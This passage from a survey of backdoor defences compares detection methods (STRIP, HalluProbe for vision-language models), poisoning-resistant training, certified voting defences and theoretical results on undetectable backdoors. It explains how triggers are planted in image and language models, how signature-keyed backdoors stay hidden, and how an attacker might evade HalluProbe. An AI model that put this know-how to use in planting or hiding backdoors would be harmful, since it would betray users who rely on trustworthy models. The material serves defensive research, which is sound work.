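STRIP did well on several triggers that cause problems for Neural Cleanse. With ten triggers for ten different classes, it missed at most 0.1% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The miss rate was the same for a patch that was 90% transparent. With a Hello Kitty cartoon blended over the whole image at a strength of 0.3, STRIP made no errors, but the scores were close. The highest score for a triggered image was 0.0024, and the lowest for a clean image was 0.0035. With a small opaque patch, the corresponding scores were about 0.00000001 and 0.029.

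Source-specific triggers are again a problem. Gao and colleagues planted a trigger that made the model classify images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as "horse" 98.2% of the time but mostly failed on ships and trucks. Blending a triggered frog with a truck may leave too little of the frog for the trigger to work. Triggered images still tended to score lower than clean ones, but Gao and colleagues concluded that a user would need some triggered examples to use the difference.

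The main tests of these three methods did not include a label-consistent attack. None of the methods inspects the training data, so correct labels there don't by themselves prevent them from working. Their success depends on the kind of trigger the attack leaves in the model. STRIP might miss a faint trigger that is barely strong enough to work on an unblended image, because blending weakens it further. Strengthening the trigger at test time, as Zeng and colleagues did, could make it easier to catch.

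### HalluProbe and vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and replies in text, so there is no short list of classes to search and no single set of class probabilities to score. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors that replace one word with another, such as "person" with "dog" in the description of any image with the trigger.

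HalluProbe is based on the observation that image-captioning models sometimes describe things that aren't in the picture, often when they rely more on which words are common than on what the image shows. Training on many poisoned captions that contain "dog" makes "dog" more likely in general, but a clear image normally outweighs this preference. HalluProbe weakens the image so that the preference shows in the output.

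It adds heavy random noise to a clean image $V$ to get $V'$, then compares the model's raw scores for each possible next word $y$:

$$\ell_{\text{new}}(y) = (1 + \lambda)\, \ell(y \mid V') - \lambda\, \ell(y \mid V)$$

This doubles the score from the noisy image and subtracts the score from the clear one when $\lambda = 1$, as in the main tests. Suppose "person" scores 9 on the clear image and 6 on the noisy one, while "dog" scores 4 and 6. The resulting scores are 3 for "person" and 8 for "dog", so the model writes about a dog. In one real example, a backdoored model described a skier in mid-air as a dog in a blue jacket.

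HalluProbe also generates a second description with a method that suppresses such errors, and keeps only the words that appear in the first description but not the second. It collects these words from 100 images and measures the gap between the shares of the most common word and the second most common. In a clean model the false words vary, so the gap is small. A gap above 0.023 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

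Guo and colleagues tested three open models with about 8 billion parameters: InternVL2.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL. For each model and each of six attacks, they tried to tell 24 poisoned versions from 24 clean ones. They also adapted STRIP and Neural Cleanse to the task, and gave STRIP images containing the trigger, which HalluProbe doesn't require. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models. Guessing would score 50%.

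| Attack | STRIP | Neural Cleanse | HalluProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (patch) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 95.8% |
| VL-Trojan | 58.3% | 70.8% | 93.8% |
| Color backdoor | 52.1% | 54.2% | 88.9% |
| VLOOD | 58.3% | 68.8% | 95.8% |
| BadToken | 86.1% | 59.7% | 92.4% |
| MTAttack (several target words) | 86.8% | 55.6% | 93.8% |

The two older methods still worked on a simple patch but performed close to chance on the Color backdoor. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since Guo and colleagues adapted them and set every method's threshold on models with the patch attack. A threshold that suits a patch may be badly wrong for a change of colour. HalluProbe's threshold was set the same way, but its best threshold varied only from 0.018 to 0.027 across attacks and models.

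A more recent method, ToT, applies an idea like STRIP's to the written instruction. It rewords the instruction and checks whether the answer changes less than it should. Its accuracy ranged from 69% to 94%. It also needs an input that contains the trigger, so it is better suited to checking inputs than to checking a model before release.

The abstract of *HalluProbe* reports an accuracy above 90%, which is true of the average, but 4 of the 18 combinations of model and attack fell below 90%, the lowest at 87.5%. HalluProbe caught 94% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 5 of the 72 clean ones, about 7%. If one model in 100 on a public hub had a backdoor of this kind, and HalluProbe performed as it did in these tests, only about one flagged model in eight would be backdoored. A positive result is therefore weak evidence on its own, but it could help a user decide which models to examine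 further.

All the main tests replaced "person" with "dog", so Guo and colleagues repeated them with five other pairs, including "cat" with "horse" and "boat" with "train", and accuracy hardly changed. They poisoned 5% of the data, a large share compared with the smallest image attacks. They didn't test correct-label attacks, which they expect to leave a weaker preference for the target word. It is also unclear whether the method would detect a backdoor whose output has no characteristic word, such as one that makes the model follow harmful instructions. An attacker who knew about HalluProbe might add clean captions to make the target word less dominant.

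### Text-only language models

HalluProbe depends on weakening an image, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that only reads text. Neural Cleanse is also hard to adapt because it improves a pattern by changing pixels a little at a time, and one word can't change gradually into another. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and the user also doesn't know what output to look for.

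STRIP is easier to adapt to text. Gao and colleagues suggested replacing random words in a text and checking whether the prediction stays the same. If the trigger is one word among many, most replacements will miss it and the prediction should stay the same. This test suits a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative. For a model that writes long answers, the user also has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same. Some harmless requests should get the same answer however they are worded, so an unchanged answer doesn't always indicate a trigger.

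Clean fine-tuning can still be used as a repair, but its results vary on language models too. It greatly weakened the German backdoor but left the one in Hu and colleagues' agent in place. Unlearning would need examples that contain the trigger or something close to it, and searches like Neural Cleanse can't yet reliably find one for text.

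## Training methods that resist poisoning, and what can be proved

A developer who runs the training can also change how the network learns so that it doesn't learn the backdoor. The evidence for most of these methods is tests against known attacks. A few have a proof, which also covers attacks not yet invented but holds only under strict limits.

### Unlearning what the network learns too fast

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021; not the Li who wrote the survey *Backdoor Learning*) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks in turn and tracked the training loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The loss fell faster on the poisoned images for all nine attacks, and for six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. Stronger attacks made the loss on poisoned images fall faster. An attacker can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is slow to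 learn needs more poisoned images.

Deleting the images whose loss falls first doesn't work well enough. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and a few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 of them. After about 20 passes, many clean images have a low loss too. Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap. For the first 20 of 100 passes, they replace each image's loss $\ell$ with

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma) \cdot \ell$$

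where $\gamma = 0.5$. Training lowers a loss above 0.5 as usual, but pushes a loss below 0.5 back up. A cross-entropy loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, so the network stays only moderately sure of an ordinary bird. Poisoned images tend to fall through this floor anyway, because the network learns them so quickly.

The method then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In the remaining passes, it minimises the average loss on all the other images minus the average loss on this 1%. Subtracting the second average makes the network unlearn whatever connects these images to their label.

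With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, 5,000 images contain the trigger, but the method sets aside only 500 images. Even if all 500 are poisoned, the other 4,500 still reinforce the backdoor during training. The formula suggests why the 500 can outweigh them. It counts the averages over the two groups equally, so the 500 have a combined weight of 1, while the 4,500 are spread among the 49,500 remaining images and have a combined weight of only 0.09.

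On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of *BadNets* from 100% to 3%, and that of Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack from 99.8% to zero. It did less well on blended triggers, which still succeeded 16% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect this is because a pattern mixed into the background resembles something clean photographs might contain.

Data augmentation may explain part of the improvement. Li and colleagues trained the undefended networks without it, because it hinders backdoors, but used cropping, flipping and blanked-out squares with every defence. In earlier tests, cropping and flipping alone had almost stopped a one-corner version of the label-consistent attack. The method's clean accuracy averaged 84.8% over ten attacks, compared with 89.1% for a network trained on clean data, although the abstract claims the two are the same. That claim is nearly true for the two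 correct-label attacks.

The method works surprisingly well even when much of the training data is poisoned. When half the training set was poisoned, *BadNets* succeeded 5% of the time and the blended attack 27%. Very small attacks could be harder to stop. If only 20 CIFAR-10 images are poisoned, at least 480 of the 500 set-aside images are clean, so the network unlearns mostly correct answers for the rest of its training.

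### Learning features without labels

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, blame the labels. In networks trained the usual way, they found that poisoned images form a cluster of their own, whether their labels are wrong or correct. When they trained on the same images without labels, a poisoned frog's representation lay among those of other frogs. Their defence has three steps:

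1. Discard the labels and train the feature extractor with SimCLR. This method makes two randomly altered versions of each image and teaches the network to give them similar representations.
2. Freeze the extractor and train the last layers on all the images with their labels. Keep the half of the images with the lowest loss as trusted.
3. Train the whole network further, using labels for the trusted half only.

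A low loss is a sign of clean data here, whereas in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* it was a sign of poison. This is because the frozen extractor places the mislabelled frog among the other frogs, so the last layers can't easily learn to classify it as a bird, and its loss stays high.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Labels | Success before and after *Anti-Backdoor Learning* | Success before and after decoupled training |
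|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | Wrong | 100%, 3.0% | 100%, 1.0% |
| Blended pattern | Wrong | 100%, 16.2% | 98.3%, 1.7% |
| Slight warping of the image | Wrong | not tested | 98.6%, 0.4% |
| Perturbed images with a patch | Correct | 99.8%, 0% | 99.2%, 0.3% |
| Faint wave pattern | Correct | 99.5%, 0.1% | not tested |

To test decoupled training, Huang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set in the mislabelled attacks and 25% of the target class in the correct-label attack. The correct-label attack's success rate had fallen to about 6% by the end of the second step, probably because the network can already recognise a bird without the trigger. Sorting by loss shouldn't help much against this attack, since a poisoned image of a bird labelled "bird" may well end up in the trusted half.

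The first step provides most of the protection. When Huang and colleagues trained the extractor with labels and kept the other steps, all four attacks in this comparison still succeeded at least 98% of the time. The third step mainly restores accuracy, from about 82% to between 91% and 92%. On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points for *BadNets* and 3.1 for warping, although Huang and colleagues say the loss is less than 2 points for mislabelled attacks such as these. The loss was 5.2 points for a weaker version of the label-consistent attack. On a subset of ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed.

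They also tried to break their own defence. They gave an attacker the entire clean dataset and let it design a trigger, as large as the whole image, to make poisoned images cluster even without labels. This attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on an undefended network and 1.0% of the time on a defended one. The attacker designed the trigger using one extractor, while the victim trained a different one from a new random start. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one attempt by the people who built the defence, and they did not test existing attacks on label-free learning because these fell outside their threat model.

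*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a decoy branch to the network to learn the backdoor in place of the main branch. During training on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, the attack's success rate stayed at 100% in the decoy and fell quickly to zero in the main branch. The method needs four loss terms, and removing some of them made it fail against many attacks.

### A vote with a guarantee

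*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the damage any one training sample can do, rather than trying to recognise poisoned samples. The developer splits the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions on each input by vote.

A fixed rule assigns each image to a part using only the image itself. For photographs, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. If the rule used an image's position in the list instead, one inserted image could move all the later ones into different parts. An unchanged part must also produce the same model every time, so Levine and Feizi sort the images in each part and fix the random seed.

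Adding or removing one sample then changes one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose 250 models vote, with 150 for "bird", 70 for "frog" and 30 for other classes. In the worst case, each changed sample moves a vote from "bird" to "frog" and narrows the gap by 2. After 39 changes the vote is 111 to 109, and "bird" still wins. A 40th change makes it 110 to 110. Ties go to the class with the lower number in the list of classes, so "bird" survives 40 changes if it comes before "frog" and 39 if it comes after. In general, the number of changes that can't affect the answer is

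$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and the last term is 1 if the rival class comes earlier in the list. This number is the certificate. It holds for any poisoned samples, with correct or incorrect labels, however the attacker made them.

Altering an image counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part of the training set and may add the new version to another. A certificate of 39 changes therefore covers 39 stamped copies added as in *BadNets*, but only 19 bird images that a label-consistent attacker has altered.

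### What the guarantee means for a triggered image

The certificate guarantees that models trained on poisoned data give the same answer to an input as models trained on clean data would have given. If the clean-trained models would have classified a photograph of a horse with a patch in the corner as a horse, the models trained on poisoned data will too.

This doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the condition that the trigger must not already work on a model trained without poison. An arbitrary patch normally meets this condition, but a pattern that also acts as an adversarial perturbation might not.

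A developer who has only the suspect data can still use the certificate, because the guarantee holds whether the starting data is clean or poisoned. If the vote on an incoming image is 150 to 70 and the attacker made at most 39 changes to the training data, a model trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. But the developer has to guess how many changes the attacker made. The published certificates are also for ordinary test images, and an image with a trigger may split the vote more evenly.

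### The cost in accuracy and computing

Each model sees only a small part of the data. With 250 parts, a CIFAR-10 model trains on about 200 images.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
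| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The last column gives the number of changes at which half of all test images are still both correctly classified and certified. For CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, the vote gets only 55.7% of images right, so the figure of 5 is near the low end for correctly classified images, many of which have larger certificates.

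Even so, the CIFAR-10 results are weak. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these images correctly, and the best median certificate covers only nine added images, while attackers have succeeded with 20. The vote may resist more poison than the proof covers, since a real attacker is unlikely to change a vote with every poisoned sample.

Training takes less computation than the number of models suggests, because each image is used to train only one of them. On one graphics processor, the times that Levine and Feizi report add up to about 75 minutes for 50 CIFAR-10 models and 13.5 hours for 3,000 MNIST models. After training, the developer has to run every model on every input. The number of poisoned examples a certificate covers can't exceed half the number of models, so covering the 250 documents that were enough to backdoor language models would require at least 500 models, each trained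 on a separate share of the text.

If the attacker can change only labels, the developer can do much better. A second version of the method learns features from all the images without their labels, much as Huang and colleagues do, and divides only the labels into parts. With 1,000 parts, it classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its predictions for half the test images were certified to withstand at least 392 label changes. The guarantee covers the dishonest annotator who mislabels people in sunglasses, but not an attacker who stamps a patch on the images.

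*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each sample in several of the voting models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task needs $n$ clean samples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned ones in a training set of $N$. Voting already comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided each model uses the most data-efficient learning method available. The conjecture is unproven in general, but if it is true, larger guarantees will have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

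### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, prove a stronger guarantee against triggers. Their certificate covers the poisoned data and the altered test image together, so the model's prediction for a triggered image must match what a cleanly trained model would predict for the same image without the trigger. The guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much the attacker can change each image.

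Their developer trains thousands of models. Each one trains on $k$ images drawn at random from the training set, with random noise added to every image, and the developer also adds noise to the test image. Suppose the attacker changes each poisoned image by at most $\varepsilon$ and the test image by at most $\varepsilon_t$, measured by the $\ell_2$ norm, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The attack can then shift a class's share of the vote by at most

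$$\sum_{s=0}^{k} \Pr[\,s \text{ of the } k \text{ images are poisoned}\,] \left( 2\Phi\!\left( \frac{\sqrt{s\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon_t^2}}{2\sigma} \right) - 1 \right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Drawing few images keeps $s$ small, and adding more noise makes the term in brackets smaller. Rose and Oprea use a tighter limit built from the same ingredients.

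The defence was tested against a correct-label backdoor on MNIST-17, which contains only the 1s and 7s from MNIST, about 13,000 images. With 2% of the training images poisoned, it still correctly classified and certified over 45% of the test images. An earlier method, RAB, also adds noise but trains every model on the full dataset, including the poison. It could no longer certify any test images once about 0.5% of the training images were poisoned.

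The permitted changes are tiny, at most 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 1 turns a single pixel from black to white, which is the smallest trigger in *BadNets*. The *Checkerboard* pattern changes every value by 10 out of 255, which comes to about 2.2 on a CIFAR-10 image. Rose and Oprea studied poisoned training data without a trigger at test time, and found that raising the limit to 2 on MNIST removed nearly all the benefit of adding noise. The tests needed 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and the certificates hold with high probability, not certainty.

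Other recent work tries to certify a single model trained in an ordinary way. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does this for models trained by gradient descent, and covers other changes to the data as well as poisoning. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to certify every case that is safe and no others, but the time needed to solve a mixed-integer program can grow exponentially with its size. Lin and colleagues offer what they believe is the first certificate for finding poisoned samples.

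The main results here use datasets of at most 60,000 small images. Abbasi and colleagues list certifiable defences as one of the field's persistent gaps, and Rose and Oprea's 2026 results haven't closed it.

### Backdoors and spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) ask which learning problems allow a backdoor. They assume two classes of roughly similar size and a type of model that can classify all clean data perfectly. The developer picks any model of that type that makes the fewest errors on the training set. The attacker adds mislabelled images with a patch that doesn't change their true class.

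Linear classifiers make the idea clear. One could learn a white square on MNIST digits because the clean digits never use the pixels in that corner. The same is possible for any trigger $\eta$ that points in an unused direction, at right angles to all the clean images. The score of a triggered image is

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

and training can make the last term as large as it likes without changing any answer on clean images. Manoj and Blum call the general version of this freedom memorisation capacity. It is the largest number of separate groups of unusual inputs to which the model can give any combination of labels while staying correct on ordinary data. In their setting, a backdoor is possible only if there is capacity of this kind.

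The number of poisoned samples that is enough for their attack depends on how complex the type of model is and how reliable the backdoor must be, but not on the amount of clean data. Four years later, Souly and colleagues found a near-constant count in language models. The earlier result doesn't explain why that count was as low as 250, because the theoretical number grows with complexity and would be enormous for a large network.

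A linear model that has to separate the classes by a wide margin with small weights can't fit both the clean data and enough samples poisoned with a small patch, so failure to fit the training set is a warning sign of poisoning. Under further assumptions, training on adversarially perturbed examples can also detect the poison. Manoj and Blum show that learning a model without the backdoor and identifying the poisoned samples are then nearly equivalent problems. These results don't cover correct-label attacks. Choosing a smaller network may also reduce accuracy, since nobody knows in advance how much capacity the real task needs.

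### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally. For example, one employee in a face dataset might wear sunglasses in many photographs, either because the employee likes sunglasses or because an insider added the photographs to plant a backdoor. If the files are identical in both cases, any program that examines only the files must give the same verdict in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

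Every filter relies on an assumption about the poison. Spectral signatures work only if the poisoned examples add a lot of variation in one direction, and *Anti-Backdoor Learning* works only if the network learns those examples early. Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and they build a detection method on a formal version of that assumption. An attacker could try to evade this method by making the trigger weaker than some natural feature, but a weaker trigger would probably need more poisoned images or work less often.

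The argument also does not rule out using evidence from outside the dataset. For example, a developer may know who submitted each photograph, or have a few examples that an expert has checked.

### Backdoors planted by a malicious trainer

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves the most pessimistic of these results. It concerns a dishonest trainer, like the one in *BadNets*, and is easy to misapply to other attackers.

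Their first construction works on any model. The trainer adds a check for a valid digital signature, made with a secret key and hidden in small changes to the input. If the check finds one, the model gives the trainer's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves as before. A user who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, but one who could inspect the model's workings might notice the check.

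The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a narrower class of models, which compute random features of the input and train only the part that follows. The trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that have a secret pattern. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish these from the numbers an honest trainer would draw.

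The proof therefore rules out a general test for backdoors in models from untrusted trainers, but not prevention. For the second construction, a user could supply the random numbers and repeat the training to check the result, although that loses most of the benefit of outsourcing the training. A contributor who only supplies data can't use these constructions, because they control neither the random numbers nor the weights.

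*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Goldwasser and colleagues did not check whether someone without the secret key could find adversarial perturbations that work just as well. If they could, the key would give the trainer little advantage. The paper's construction keeps that advantage and makes the backdoor statistically undetectable, which is a stronger guarantee than hiding it from efficient tests. It adds that related constructions built on program obfuscation, which hides how a program works, are still far from practical.

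Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoned labels can't achieve this kind of secrecy. Call the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger $V$. If $V$ affects training only through the labels of the poisoned data, then the victim's own training procedure has learned $V$ from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a copy of the rule. If the backdoor misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and goes off by mistake on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, the copy is wrong on at most

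$$\max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

of inputs. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the victim's model.

In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko used two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's copy improved together with the easier rule, but neither did better than chance with the rule based on a hard cryptographic problem.

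The theorem excludes poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised to suit the trigger, so it doesn't cover attacks such as *Sleeper Agent*. It also concerns recovering the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor. The defender needs examples labelled as triggered or not, drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's. Kaneko suggests getting them from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident, but a developer who has not yet had an incident may have none.
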